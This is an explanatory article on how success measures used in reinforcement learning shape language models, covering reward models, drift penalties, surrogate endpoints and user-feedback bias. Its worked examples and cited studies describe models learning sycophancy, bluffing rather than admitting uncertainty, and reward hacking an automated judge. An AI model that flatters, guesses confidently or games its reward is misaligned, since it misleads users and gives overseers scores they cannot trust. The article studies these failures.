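# Choosing what counts as success when training an AI model: population feedback and fixed metrics

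## How a success measure shapes a trained model

A language model is a program that writes text one fragment at a time, picking each fragment according to probabilities that depend on its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. The first stage, pretraining, adjusts the weights so that the model predicts text from the web and elsewhere. A shorter stage then trains it to imitate good answers to questions. After these stages, the model can answer almost any question in many ways, some much better than others. To make the better answers more common, developers use reinforcement learning, which scores the model's own responses and makes those with higher scores more likely.

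Developers want a model to produce some outcome, such as a patient who recovers or a programmer whose software works, but they can seldom score that outcome directly. A patient may take weeks to recover, while training requires a score within seconds or minutes. Developers therefore choose something they can score instead. The score they use is the success measure, and it is called a proxy when it stands in for an outcome that nobody can score directly.

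The two main sources of success measures are population feedback and fixed metrics. Population feedback consists of scores from many people who use or test a model. People may give their opinions directly through ratings, surveys or votes, or developers may infer them from behaviour, such as whether people come back or keep an edit. A fixed metric is a scoring rule that developers choose in advance and that doesn't depend on who is using the model, such as whether an answer matches a known one.

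### The reinforcement loop

The training loop starts with a prompt, such as a question from a stored collection. The model writes several responses, which differ because it picks fragments of text partly at random. A scoring procedure gives each response a number, called the reward. An algorithm then adjusts every weight so that responses with high rewards become slightly more probable and those with low rewards slightly less, and the loop repeats with the next prompt. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes ChatGPT's training similarly, with rewards that mix correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answer.

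Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) explains that the reward is usually one number for the whole response. If a response contains nine true sentences and one false one, the algorithm raises or lowers the probability of all ten together. Many algorithms also compare each reward with the average for the same prompt, so a mediocre answer becomes more likely if the others were worse. Only responses that the model produces during training can be rewarded, so training mostly strengthens things the model already does occasionally.

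A model uses the same weights for every prompt, so a training update that makes its comments on one person's poem kinder also slightly changes what it writes about another person's business plan. Developers rely on this effect. Lambert finds it remarkable that gains on the training questions carry over to questions that weren't used in training. Bad habits can carry over in the same way.

### Where the reward comes from

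Population feedback usually shapes a model indirectly. A training run produces far more responses than people could read, so developers collect a limited set of human judgements and train a second model, the reward model, to predict them. The reward model then scores the responses. According to Lambert, people compared responses to about 33,000 prompts for InstructGPT, the OpenAI model whose training method ChatGPT followed, and the reinforcement learning stage used 31,000 prompts.

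Those judgements are mostly comparisons, in which a person sees two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one. Telling a good answer from a bad one is much easier than writing a good one, which is a large part of why the method works. But Lambert points out in *Preference Data* that the chosen response only has to be better than the alternative, and both may be wrong.

To turn picks into scores, most reward models rely on a formula from statistics, the Bradley-Terry model. It assumes that every response has a hidden strength, and that the chance of one response beating another depends only on the gap between their scores. With r(A) and r(B) for the scores of responses A and B:

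P(people prefer A to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

When two responses have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of winning. A gap of 1 gives the higher-scored response a 73% chance, and a gap of 2 gives it 88%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the choices people made as probable as possible. For each comparison, the loss, which training tries to reduce, is minus the logarithm of the probability that the reward model gave to the winning response. The loss is therefore large for a confident wrong prediction and almost zero for a confident right one.

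Adding 10 to every score doesn't change any prediction about which answer people will prefer. A score therefore has meaning only relative to other scores, and no particular score marks an answer as "true" or "good enough". An answer's truth affects its score only to the extent that the people comparing the answers noticed it and cared about it.

Training on a fixed metric can use a verifier instead of a reward model. The verifier is a program that checks whether a response is correct and returns a reward. If a prompt asks for the sum of all primes below 20, the verifier extracts the final number from the response and returns 1 if it is 77 and 0 otherwise. For software, it runs the code against a set of tests and usually returns 1 only if every test passes, though some developers award partial credit. The reward does not depend on how the model reached its answer. Lambert dates the method's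 spread through the industry to two reasoning models, OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek R1.

The verifier's score and the approval score are both usually proxies for the real goal. Wahi (2026) observes in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* that a test suite checks only some of the many requirements in a software specification. A program can pass its tests and still be slow, insecure or useless to the person who wanted it.

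### The penalty for drifting

With nothing to hold it back, the loop can carry a model a long way from where it started: into repeated text, sudden changes of language, or strings of rare tokens (the text fragments a model works with) that happen to score well through some quirk of the reward model. Developers therefore usually subtract a penalty for drift, and train the model to maximise

average reward − b × drift

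Drift here is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, or KL, between the model in training and the one it started as. It is the average of log(new probability / old probability) over responses from the model in training. It is zero if nothing has changed, and it grows large when the model often gives responses that the starting model hardly ever gave. The larger the number b, the more training penalizes drift and the closer the model stays to its starting point, even where moving away would increase reward.

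The best possible trade between reward and drift has an exact form:

new probability ∝ old probability × exp(reward / b)

The sign ∝ means "in proportion to", so the last step is to rescale the results until they add up to 1. Lambert derives the rule by rearranging the objective until only a constant and a KL divergence between the trained model and the right-hand side of the formula remain. A KL divergence is smallest, at zero, when the two sides are identical, so the best model is the one the formula describes. Real training only approximates this, but the rule is simple enough to work through an example by hand.

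### Three answers to one question

In an invented example, someone shows a model an invalid proof they are proud of and asks whether it is valid. The model can give three answers, each equally likely at the start: a blunt correct one, a flattering wrong one and "I don't know". Of the people who see each answer, 52% approve of the blunt one, 71% of the flattering one and 30% of "I don't know". A checker that has the right verdict gives the blunt answer 1 and the other two 0. The example also assumes that the reward model predicts approval perfectly, so none of the trouble comes from its errors, and that b is 0.1.

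For approval, the three exponentials are exp(5.2), exp(7.1) and exp(3.0), or about 181, 1,212 and 20. Dividing each by their total gives the new probabilities. The last column of the table shows how much each outcome is worth to the person asking. A false assurance counts as twice as bad as a correct answer is good.

| Answer | At the start | Approval | After approval training | Checker's reward | After checker training | Value of the outcome |
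|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blunt, correct | 33% | 0.52 | 13% | 1 | 99.99% | 1 |
| Flattering, wrong | 33% | 0.71 | 86% | 0 | under 0.01% | −2 |
| "I don't know" | 33% | 0.30 | 1% | 0 | under 0.01% | 0 |

Approval training has turned a 19-point lead in approval into odds of nearly seven to one. The average value of an answer was −0.33 before training. Approval training lowers it to −1.59, while checker training raises it to almost exactly 1. Average approval rises from 51% to 68% during approval training, so anyone watching only that number would call the run a success. The model has learned sycophancy, which means telling people what they want to hear at the expense of what is true or good for them. This can happen without anyone wanting a sycophantic model. Most people approved of the correct answer, but even more approved of the other one.

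The drift penalty stops approval training at 86% flattery. Going to 100% would raise average approval by 0.20 but incur a penalty of 0.11, for a net gain of 0.09. Stopping at 86% raises approval by 0.17 and incurs a penalty of 0.06, for a net gain of 0.11. With b at 1 instead of 0.1, the model would barely move, to 33%, 40% and 27%, and the average value would fall only to −0.47. But the same b would limit checker training to 58% correct answers and an average value of 0.15. Because the penalty limits both the harm from a bad measure and the benefit from a good one, how strong to make it depends on how reliable the measure is.

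The example favors the checker because the question has a definite answer and the checker has it. When someone asks for a clear explanation of opportunity cost or help with a condolence letter, no program can compare the response with an answer key. Readers' opinions may then be the best evidence available.

### When the model does not know

Now suppose the model has no idea whether the proof is valid. The honest response is "I don't know", but neither measure rewards it. It has the lowest approval rate, at 30%. The checker gives it 0, the same as a wrong answer, while a guess could score 1.

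On a harder question with many possible answers, a guess might be right one time in ten. The checker would then give guessing an average score of 0.1, more than the 0 for admitting ignorance. If a wrong guess does as much damage as the flattering answer did, its real value is 0.1 × 1 − 0.9 × 2, or −1.7. On those values, a guess is worth making only when the model has more than a two-thirds chance of being right, but the checker rewards guessing at any chance above zero. Repeating a single question enough times would eventually teach the model the answer, but training on thousands of different questions can instead teach it the habit of guessing.

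Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that models keep producing plausible falsehoods partly because the usual ways of training and grading them reward guessing over admitting uncertainty, as many school exams do. They propose changing the scoring of the main existing benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models, because adding another test for made-up facts would leave the old incentive in place. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) argues that human raters, too, often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, and that reward models inherit this preference. Switching from approval to a correctness check therefore fixes the flattery in the example but not the bluffing.

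### Reward hacking, over-optimisation and two older laws

Approval training in the example is a case of reward hacking, which means earning a high reward in a way that defeats the purpose of the measure. *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible* (2026) counts any behaviour that raises the proxy reward while lowering the "true reward", which is the one the researchers would be happy to see a model maximise. Wahi's definition is wider and includes exploits that leave quality unchanged. In one production system that Wahi describes, a change to the model's written instructions raised its pass rate with an automated judge from 23.1% to 80.0%, because the model had begun to use vocabulary that the judge scored highly. The model's precision at its actual task, identifying defects, did not change. The wider definition seems more useful for choosing a measure, since a score that rises without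 any improvement in the work is also misleading. Neither definition requires intent, and whether a model comes to want its reward is a separate question.

Over-optimisation means training past the point where raising the proxy still improves the wanted outcome. Often early training helps and the harm comes later. In the three-answer case the decline begins at once, because the most popular answer is also the worst. Lambert separates over-optimisation from overfitting, in which a model memorises its training examples and then does badly at the same task on new ones. An over-optimised model gets better at earning the reward on new prompts as well as old, but the reward does not exactly match what its developers wanted.

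An inaccurate measure does not always harm the trained model. If a proxy overstates the quality of every response by the same amount, as Wahi supposes, it does no harm because the ranking stays the same. Damage comes from errors that favour some responses over others, especially errors that favour bad responses the model can readily produce.

Economists and people who study public programmes met the problem long before anyone trained a language model. Charles Goodhart, then an adviser at the Bank of England, stated what is now known as Goodhart's law in a paper on British monetary policy that the Reserve Bank of Australia published in 1975. Central Banking quotes it as "Any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it ..." Most people quote a later version, "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", which FORRT's *Goodhart's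 Law*, an entry in a glossary of research terms, traces to a 1997 article by Marilyn Strathern on auditing in British universities.

The original wording of Goodhart's law fits reinforcement learning rather well. Approval and correctness may go together in most of the answers an untrained model gives, and this is the statistical regularity that training relies on. Training then moves the model towards whichever answers score highest, including incorrect ones that win approval, and this weakens the regularity.

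Donald Campbell, an American psychologist who worked on how governments evaluate social programmes, also stated a law in a paper usually dated 1976: "The more any quantitative social indicator is used for social decision-making ..." and the more apt "to distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor." Campbell had published earlier versions from 1969 onwards, and *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) notes that his law arguably came before Goodhart's.

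One of Campbell's examples resembles a training run. A school programme in Texarkana paid outside contractors according to how much their pupils' test scores improved, and the contractors taught the children the answers to items on the final test. Campbell still thought achievement tests could be a good indicator of what pupils had learned, so long as teachers were teaching for general competence and the scores were not the goal.

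### Training, selecting and reporting

The effect of a measure depends largely on how the developer uses it. During training, the measure supplies the rewards, and the algorithm acts on it at every prompt. After training, developers use measures to choose among finished versions of a model. OpenAI describes testing candidates first with offline evaluations, which are fixed sets of test questions, and then with an A/B test, which randomly assigns users to different versions. In the A/B test, the company looks at thumbs up and thumbs down, preferences between side-by-side responses, and patterns of use. Developers also use measures to report on a model to outsiders. For big launches, OpenAI describes its safety testing in public documents called system cards.

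The same data can serve in more than one of these roles. When an app asks someone which of two responses is better, their choice may be used to train the next model or only to compare current ones. Lambert notes that this varies by application.

Selection puts less pressure on a measure than training does, because it chooses only among what already exists, but it can still do harm. Wahi discusses the simplest form, best-of-n, in which a system draws n responses from a model and returns the one with the highest score. If the three answers are scored by approval, four draws from the untrained model include the flattering answer 80% of the time, and ten draws include it 98% of the time. The user therefore gets flattery about as reliably as after approval training, even though the model's weights haven't changed.

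Choosing between trained models can go wrong in the same way. Suppose the developers compare the two models in an A/B test on approval. The sycophantic one scores 68% and the accurate one 52%, so the developers choose the sycophantic one. The test doesn't protect against the fault in the training because it measures approval, just as the training did. Testing both models on a few hundred questions with known answers, kept out of training, would have reversed the decision.

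A published score affects a model's weights only once developers compete on it. Kalai and colleagues think developers already tune their models to do well on the benchmarks that dominate public leaderboards, and that most of these benchmarks give no credit for "I don't know".

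## Stating the wanted outcome and testing whether a measure tracks it

Choosing a measure properly starts with stating the wanted outcome, including what should change in the world, for whom, and by when. Otherwise, developers can collect benchmark scores, thumbs up and return visits without deciding what a model is for. "Be helpful" leaves all three parts of the outcome open. A more specific outcome would be "People who ask about their blood test results can put the right questions to their doctor at the next appointment", and someone could check whether that happened.

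The developer then lists the numbers that could stand in for the outcome and assesses each one's causal link to the outcome, coverage, delay and cost, and how easily a model could game it. The causal link is the hardest of these to assess.

### What laboratories say they want

The blood-test sentence adapts an example from OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025). The company writes that it cares less about time spent or clicks than about "whether you leave the product having done what you came for", and that less time in the product often means it worked. This states an outcome fairly well, but a chat log doesn't reliably show whether the outcome occurred, since a person may close the window because they solved the problem or because they gave up.

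OpenAI also looks at whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, reasoning that people come back to useful things. Return visits are easy to count, but they are only a proxy for usefulness. People may come back out of habit or because the first answer was wrong, and they may have no reason to return if their question was fully answered. OpenAI adds that people whom ChatGPT helps will want to subscribe long term, so its goals match theirs. That may well be true on average, but it is a claim about cause and effect, and OpenAI has a commercial reason to favor return visits whether or not they show that ChatGPT helped.

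*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which sets out Anthropic's intentions for its Claude models, says Claude should be engaging only in the way that a trusted person who cares about us is engaging. We go back to such a person because it does us good, not out of compulsion. By that standard, whether a return visit counts for or against the model depends on why the person came back, which a count of visits can't show.

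The wanted outcome also needs to specify whom it is for. Anthropic distinguishes between itself, the businesses that build products on Claude and the people who use those products. Their interests can differ. For example, a tutoring company may want its pupils to stay subscribed for years, while a pupil wants to pass the exam and stop.

### Five tests for a candidate measure

To test the causal link, a developer asks whether a change to the model that raises the measure would also improve the outcome. This is a harder test than asking whether the two have moved together in the past.

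A measure's coverage is the people and the parts of the outcome it includes. Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating for the Long Term*, report the conclusions of a workshop of 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities. They warn that short experiments can contain too many heavy users, and that they leave out people who don't open the product during the test.

Delay is the wait before a measure is available. The workshop's participants said typical experiments last between three days and three months, while the results their companies care about take longer to appear. A change in how a social media platform ranks posts may take about a month to reach half its eventual effect on the number of daily users. Reinforcement learning needs a measure much sooner than three days.

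A long trial takes engineers' time as well as money, and it keeps the better version of a product from some participants.

The test for gaming is to imagine the easiest way to raise the number and ask whether anyone would want the result. One workshop participant described a team that finds that engagement on day 7 predicts engagement on day 60. The team could then raise day-7 engagement by sending everyone a notification every seven days, but day-7 engagement would no longer predict day-60 engagement as it had before.

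### Surrogate endpoints and a heart drug that killed

People usually trust a proxy because it correlates with the outcome they want. Meta, for example, chose one signal for training its chatbot models by how well it correlated with users coming back. Medicine has long experience of how this can go wrong, because doctors often can't wait for the outcome they care about and rely on a short-term measurement instead, which statisticians call a surrogate endpoint. *The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of cancer studies that use tumour size in place of deaths.

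In the 1980s, doctors knew that heart-attack survivors with frequent extra heartbeats were more likely to die, and many prescribed drugs to suppress the extra beats. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested whether these drugs saved lives. Patients first tried the drugs, and the main comparison included only those whose extra beats a drug had suppressed, so judged by extra beats alone, the treatment had already worked. According to the trial's 1991 report in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, 63 of the 755 patients who received encainide or flecainide died during an average follow-up of ten months, compared with 26 of the 743 who received a placebo.

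The correlation had been real, but extra beats were probably in large part a sign of damaged heart muscle. The drugs did not repair that damage, and they could themselves set off fatal rhythms.

The statistician Ross Prentice published a stricter condition for surrogates in 1989. Under Prentice's criterion, once we know the surrogate's value for a patient, knowing which treatment the patient received gives no further information about the outcome. In symbols,

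P(Y | S, X, W) = P(Y | S, X)

where Y is the outcome, S the surrogate, W the treatment and X whatever we knew about the patient beforehand. For a language model, W is the version of the model that a person used. If approval met the criterion as a surrogate for learning, two similar pupils who gave the same approval would learn equally well on average, whichever version had taught them.

Athey and colleagues describe two ways a surrogate can fail. First, the treatment may affect the outcome by a route that bypasses the surrogate. For example, smaller school classes may raise later earnings through skills that test scores don't capture. Second, a hidden common cause may affect both the surrogate and the outcome, so that they move together even though raising the surrogate has little effect on the outcome.

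An invented tutoring example shows how these failures can reverse a result. Pupils who solve ten more exercises a week score 4 marks higher in the exam. A new version of the tutor gives bigger hints, and pupils solve ten more exercises a week, so the developers expect a gain of 4 marks. But half of the original difference arose because keen pupils both do more exercises and score higher, so the extra exercises add only 2 marks. The bigger hints also give pupils less practice at working things out, which lowers their scores by 7 marks. Overall, scores fall by 5 marks, even though the number of exercises solved rose and had always correlated with exam results.

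Statisticians call this the surrogate paradox: a treatment improves the surrogate, the surrogate goes with better outcomes, and the treatment makes the outcome worse.

### More searches and worse results at Bing

*Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* (Kohavi, Deng and colleagues, 2012) describes a fault in an experiment at Bing, Microsoft's search engine, that gave some users very poor search results. Among those users, distinct queries per person rose by more than 10% and revenue per person by more than 30%. Bing's executives had chosen share of queries and revenue per search as two of their main long-term goals, so the fault looked like a large improvement on the measures closest to those goals.

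The users searched again because their first attempt had failed, and they clicked on ads because the ads had become more relevant than the results. Kohavi and colleagues compare this to a shop that raises its prices, which brings in more money until the customers go elsewhere.

Their remedy began with arithmetic:

queries per month = users per month × sessions per user × queries per session

A session starts with a query and ends after 30 minutes without activity. The number of users can't be a measure in an A/B test, because the experimenters decide how many people see each version. Queries per session should usually fall as a search engine improves, because people find what they want sooner, but it can also fall because they give up. That leaves sessions per user, which Microsoft made a key part of its measure for Bing experiments, reasoning that satisfied people search with Bing more often.

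A later Bing experiment gives this choice some support. Sigerson and colleagues describe how Bing deliberately made its results less relevant. People at first put more effort into refining their queries, but they gradually came back less often. So return visits did reflect the worse search results, though with a delay.

Only part of this lesson applies to chatbots. The number of messages in a conversation is ambiguous in the same way as the number of queries in a session, so developers should be wary of it too. Return visits work as a measure of success for search because people can usually tell when a search has failed. But someone who receives a confident wrong answer or undeserved praise from a chatbot may leave satisfied and come back the next day.

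### How often short-term measures point the wrong way

CAST and Bing are memorable partly because they are unusual. Most workshop participants thought that an effect seldom changes direction between the short and the long run, and that published accounts exaggerate the problem because reversals make better stories. In one report they cite, Microsoft found no experiment whose statistically significant result later became significant in the opposite direction.

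*Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) compares predictions from the first 14 days of 200 Netflix A/B tests with the effects measured on day 63. The two led to the same statistical conclusion about 95% of the time. However, the predictions identified only 79% of the versions that deserved a launch on the 63-day results by one count, and 65% by another. Overall agreement can easily be high if most changes have no detectable effect, so the lower figures are more useful to someone looking for improvements.

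One of the exceptions to the workshop's rule, changes to the quality of what people see, matters a good deal for language models. Facebook gave some users a feed with fewer of its usual quality filters, such as clickbait filters. After a month, these users were more active by most measures and saw about 0.4% more posts. After two years, they were less active than everyone else. YouTube ranked "trashy" videos lower and lost 0.5% of watch time within three weeks, but by three months watch time had passed that of the comparison group. A new version of a language model mostly changes the quality of its answers, so developers should expect more of these reversals than a streaming service finds when it tests its menus.

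The reassuring evidence has two further weaknesses. Companies tend to stop obviously bad experiments early, which leaves little long-run data on harmful changes. The platforms also mostly check a short-term business measure against a long-term one, so even if this week's use predicts use in six months, a company still doesn't know whether its users are better off.

### Predicting a delayed outcome with a surrogate index

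When an outcome takes years, a developer can combine several early measures into a prediction of it, which Athey and colleagues call a surrogate index. Their method needs two datasets. The first comes from an experiment and includes the early measures and who received the treatment, but not the final outcome, which hasn't happened yet. The second usually consists of older records of other people. It includes the early measures and the final outcome, but no information about treatment.

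The researchers use the older records to learn how the early measures predict the outcome. They then apply that formula to everyone in the experiment, and the difference between the average predictions for the treated and untreated groups is the estimated long-term effect. With a linear formula this comes to

estimated effect = c₁ × (effect on measure 1) + c₂ × (effect on measure 2) + …

where each c is the weight that the older records gave to that measure.

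The estimate is right if three assumptions hold:

- Nothing unmeasured influenced both who received the treatment and how they fared. Random assignment guarantees this.
- The early measures together satisfy Prentice's criterion, so the treatment has no other route to the outcome.
- The early measures predict the outcome in the same way for the people in the experiment as for the people in the older records. Athey and colleagues call this comparability.

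They tested the method on GAIN, a Californian programme of the 1980s that helped welfare recipients find work. In a randomised trial at one site, Riverside, the programme raised the average employment rate over the following nine years by 6.4 percentage points. The researchers set that result aside and tried to estimate it from early data, using 13,725 people at three other sites to learn the weights. The index gave an estimate of 6.1 points with six quarters of data on employment, earnings and welfare payments, but only 1.1 points with one quarter.

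The simplest alternative was to assume that the effect on employment over the first six quarters would last. This gave 11.7 points, nearly twice the true effect, because much of the programme's early benefit faded. Yet the workshop's participants found that a short-term version of the long-term measure is often hard to beat. These findings are compatible because the participants mostly judged a measure by whether it led to the right decision, and 11.7 has the same sign as 6.4. But anyone weighing the programme's benefits against its costs would want the more accurate figure.

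Several early measures can also be harder to game than one. Athey and colleagues imagine a researcher who learns from informative ads how clicks relate to purchases, then uses clicks to predict purchases from other ads. The researcher would predict many purchases from a clickbait ad that sells nothing. Adding time spent on the seller's website would reduce the error, since people who arrive by clickbait tend to leave quickly.

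The method's main weakness is that researchers with only the two sets of data can't check its assumptions. Athey and colleagues prove that if the treatment has another route to the outcome, and the outcome can take any value, the data are consistent with an effect of any size. The usual margins of error don't account for this possibility. Sigerson and colleagues point to a 21-month advertising experiment at Pandora, an internet radio service, in which predictions from observational data were often biased and sometimes had the wrong sign. They conclude that nobody can validate a surrogate index without running at least some long experiments, though even a few are very informative. For a developer of language models, the comparability assumption is the most worrying, because users may respond quite differently to a new model than they did to the one in the records.

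### Programmers who felt faster

Sometimes the people giving feedback can't observe the outcome at all, even when they are experts with no wish to flatter anyone. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, found a clear example when it tested whether AI tools made experienced programmers faster. Becker, Rush and colleagues describe the trial in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025).

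They recruited 16 developers who had contributed to large open-source projects for five years on average, and paid them $150 an hour. Each developer listed real tasks, mostly of two hours or less, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then used a simulated coin flip to decide whether AI was allowed on each task. When it was, most developers used the code editor Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. Fixing the tasks before the coin flip avoided a problem with earlier studies that counted lines of code or submitted changes. AI can increase both by making code wordier or splitting the same work into more pieces.

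| Change in time taken when developers could use AI | |
|---|---|
| Developers' forecast beforehand | 24% less |
| Machine learning experts' forecast | 38% less |
| Economists' forecast | 39% less |
| Developers' estimate afterwards | 20% less |
| Measured over 246 tasks | 19% more |

The developers' forecasts of how long a task would take correlated fairly well with the actual times, at about 0.6. But they misjudged the difference AI made, which nobody can observe directly, because a developer who finishes a task with AI never sees how long it would have taken without it. They may also have been reporting a different benefit, since some found working with AI less effortful, and easier work might feel as if it takes less time.

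The slowdown was measured with early-2025 tools, used by developers who knew their projects extremely well. With 16 developers, the plausible values ranged widely, from 2% to 39% more time. The gap between how fast the developers felt they were working and their measured speed is a more durable finding than the slowdown.

METR tried to update the figures with a second trial, which began in August 2025 with 57 developers, ten of them from the original study. METR (2026) estimated in February that tasks took the returning developers 18% less time with AI and the new recruits 4% less, though both ranges of uncertainty included no effect. METR thinks the true speed-up is probably larger and calls the new data unreliable, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and 30% to 50% of participants said they had held back tasks that they didn't want to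 do without AI. The lower pay, $50 an hour, probably made this worse. In the post *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study*, a participant in the first trial reported also holding back important or daunting tasks. A randomised trial can therefore have a coverage problem too, because it measures the effect only on tasks that people are willing to have randomly assigned.

Time is also only a proxy for useful work. In a survey of 349 technical workers, METR (2026) asked separately about speed and about the value of what people produced. The median answers were that AI made people three times as fast but increased the value of their work by a factor of only 1.4 to 2, depending on the wording. One likely reason is that people take on extra tasks because AI makes those tasks quick, such as building an interactive dashboard that a project doesn't need. METR's employees, who knew about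 the earlier trial, reported smaller gains in value than any other group.

### Models that did well without their users

Fixed metrics can fail just as badly. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports a medical trial, run from Oxford, that tested whether ordinary people made better decisions with help from models that already did well on medical exam questions.

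Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a person with a sudden severe headache, and agreed on the right course of action for each, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the medical conditions that might be relevant. The researchers randomly assigned 1,298 adults in the UK to one of four groups. Three groups used a language model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), and the fourth used whatever they normally would at home, mostly a search engine or a health website.

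When the researchers gave the scenarios directly to the models, the models named at least one relevant condition 94.9% of the time and chose the right action 56.3% of the time. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in fewer than 44.2%. They did no better than people without a model at choosing the right action, and worse at naming relevant conditions.

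The transcripts show where the models' knowledge failed to reach participants' answers. The models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of conversations. When they didn't, it was often because participants had left out important symptoms. In 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the participant's first message gave only part of the necessary information. Even when a model did mention a relevant condition, many participants left it out of their final answer. On average, a model suggested about two conditions per conversation, only a third of them correct, and participants were hardly better than chance at picking the correct ones. Two participants who described nearly identical symptoms of a brain haemorrhage received opposite advice, one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

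The usual tests showed none of this. Bean and colleagues selected 236 licensing-exam questions on the same conditions and found cases where a model scored above 80% on the questions while the people using it scored below 20%. They also replaced the participants with language models playing patients. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than real people, and their scores on each scenario did not predict how real people would do on it.

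A worried person has to decide which symptoms to mention and then what to do with the reply, and the exam questions covered neither step. Each question included every relevant fact, and the test ended with the model's answer. Training a model to score even higher on such questions would not change either step.

The trial ran in 2024, and later models are much more capable. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to do better on medical benchmarks but are unsure whether users will benefit. The trial's measure is also limited, because the participants weren't ill and choosing the right service for an imaginary patient doesn't show that a real patient would recover.

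### Comparing measures for a tutoring model

The five tests are easiest to apply side by side. Suppose a company building an algebra tutor for 14-year-olds writes down this outcome: two months after a term with the tutor, pupils working alone on paper can solve kinds of problems they haven't practised.

The entries in the table below are rough judgements, which a real team should replace with evidence as it becomes available. The measure in the last row is very close to the wanted outcome, but its results arrive months too late to be used as rewards. The team could still run that trial once or twice, randomly assigning pupils to different versions of the tutor, to see which of the faster measures had correctly predicted the version that taught them more. The evidence from METR and from Bean and colleagues suggests that the quiz without the tutor is the most promising of the faster measures,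 and that pupils' own impressions of how much they have learned would need checking before anyone relied on them.

| Measure | Causal link to the outcome | Coverage | Delay | Cost | Ease of gaming |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thumbs up after a session | Weak: pupils may prefer to be given the answer | Only pupils who bother to rate | Seconds | Very low | Easy: praise pupils and do their homework |
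| Returning the next week | Uncertain: deadlines also bring pupils back | All pupils, but counts those who no longer need help as failures | A week | Very low | Easy: send reminders or leave lessons unfinished |
| Exercises solved with the tutor's help | Uncertain, and possibly negative if hints replace thinking | Active pupils only | Minutes | Very low | Easy: give bigger hints |
| The model's own score on algebra questions | Necessary for good teaching but far from enough | No pupils at all | Minutes | Low | Moderate: train on similar questions |
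| Test scores of simulated pupils | Unknown until compared with real pupils | No real pupils | Minutes | Low | Easy: exploit quirks of the simulation |
| Quiz without the tutor the next day, on new problems | Fairly strong, but misses forgetting | Pupils who take the quiz | A day | Moderate | Harder: drill the quiz's style of question |
| Unaided test two months after the term | Very strong: almost the outcome itself | Pupils in the trial | About five months | High | Hard, if the questions stay secret |

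## Turning user feedback into a training signal

The easiest measures to collect for the algebra tutor, thumbs up and return visits, come from people using the product. Developers who want to train on such feedback follow roughly the same steps. They pick a signal, log it with the conversation that produced it, and correct for the small number of people who respond and how they differ from other users. They then train a reward model to predict the signal, train the language model to score well on those predictions, and run an A/B test to see whether live users react as predicted. Meta and Cursor have published accounts of doing this in their products, including what went wrong.

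### Why learn from users at all

The usual alternative is to pay annotators to compare responses. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, argue that annotators are a proxy too. Annotators follow researchers' guidelines, and a chatbot's users may want something else. Users also know things that annotators can't see, such as what they meant by a vague question and whether the suggested code ran on their computer.

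Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, measured how much feedback helps models correct flawed answers. They took a strong model's answers to 500 hard questions and had another model plant errors in them, for example by swapping a cause with its effect. Two models then tried to improve the answers. The larger one fixed 86.3% of the errors unaided and 95.6% when simulated feedback explained what to change. The same feedback raised the smaller one's rate from 42.7% to 77.9%. Simply stating that something was wrong also helped a little. With 1,000 complaints from real conversations, feedback raised the larger model's success rate from 70% to 89% and the smaller one's from 26% to 53%.

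Developers often use a language model as a judge because it is cheaper than people, but the judge in this study missed much of the improvement. For some real complaints, the answer written with feedback fixed the problem and the answer written without it did not. Gemini 3.1 Pro preferred the fixed answer in only 34% of these cases for the larger model and 54% for the smaller one. Both figures are uncertain because another model decided which answers counted as fixed, and it agreed only weakly with a human annotator. Agreement was strong on the planted errors, but the judge still preferred the larger model's corrected answer only 54.6% of the time. Judges did worst on errors that models of similar ability couldn't fix alone, where a user's complaint adds most.

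The study used complaints to repair individual answers and did no training. It also set aside about half of the real complaints because they reflected one person's preferences, such as a vegan recipe. But it gives a good reason to collect feedback from users even when model judges are available.

### Few people respond, and they are not typical

Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026), in *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, cite an estimate that only 1% to 3% of users give feedback such as a thumbs up or thumbs down. This small sample is a problem mainly because it isn't random, since people with a complaint are usually more eager to respond.

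Suppose that 800 of 1,000 conversations satisfy the user. If 1% of satisfied people and 5% of dissatisfied people leave a rating, the developer receives 8 thumbs up and 10 thumbs down. Approval appears to be 44% when satisfaction is 80%. In general,

observed odds of a thumbs up = true odds of satisfaction / k

where k is how many times likelier a dissatisfied person is to respond. Here the true odds are 4 to 1 and k is 5, so the observed odds are 0.8 to 1.

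More ratings won't fix this, because the developer has two counts, thumbs up and thumbs down, but three unknowns: the share of people who were satisfied, the response rate among them, and the response rate among everyone else. The same 8 thumbs up and 10 thumbs down would arrive if only 40% of people were satisfied and 2% of them responded, along with 1.7% of the others.

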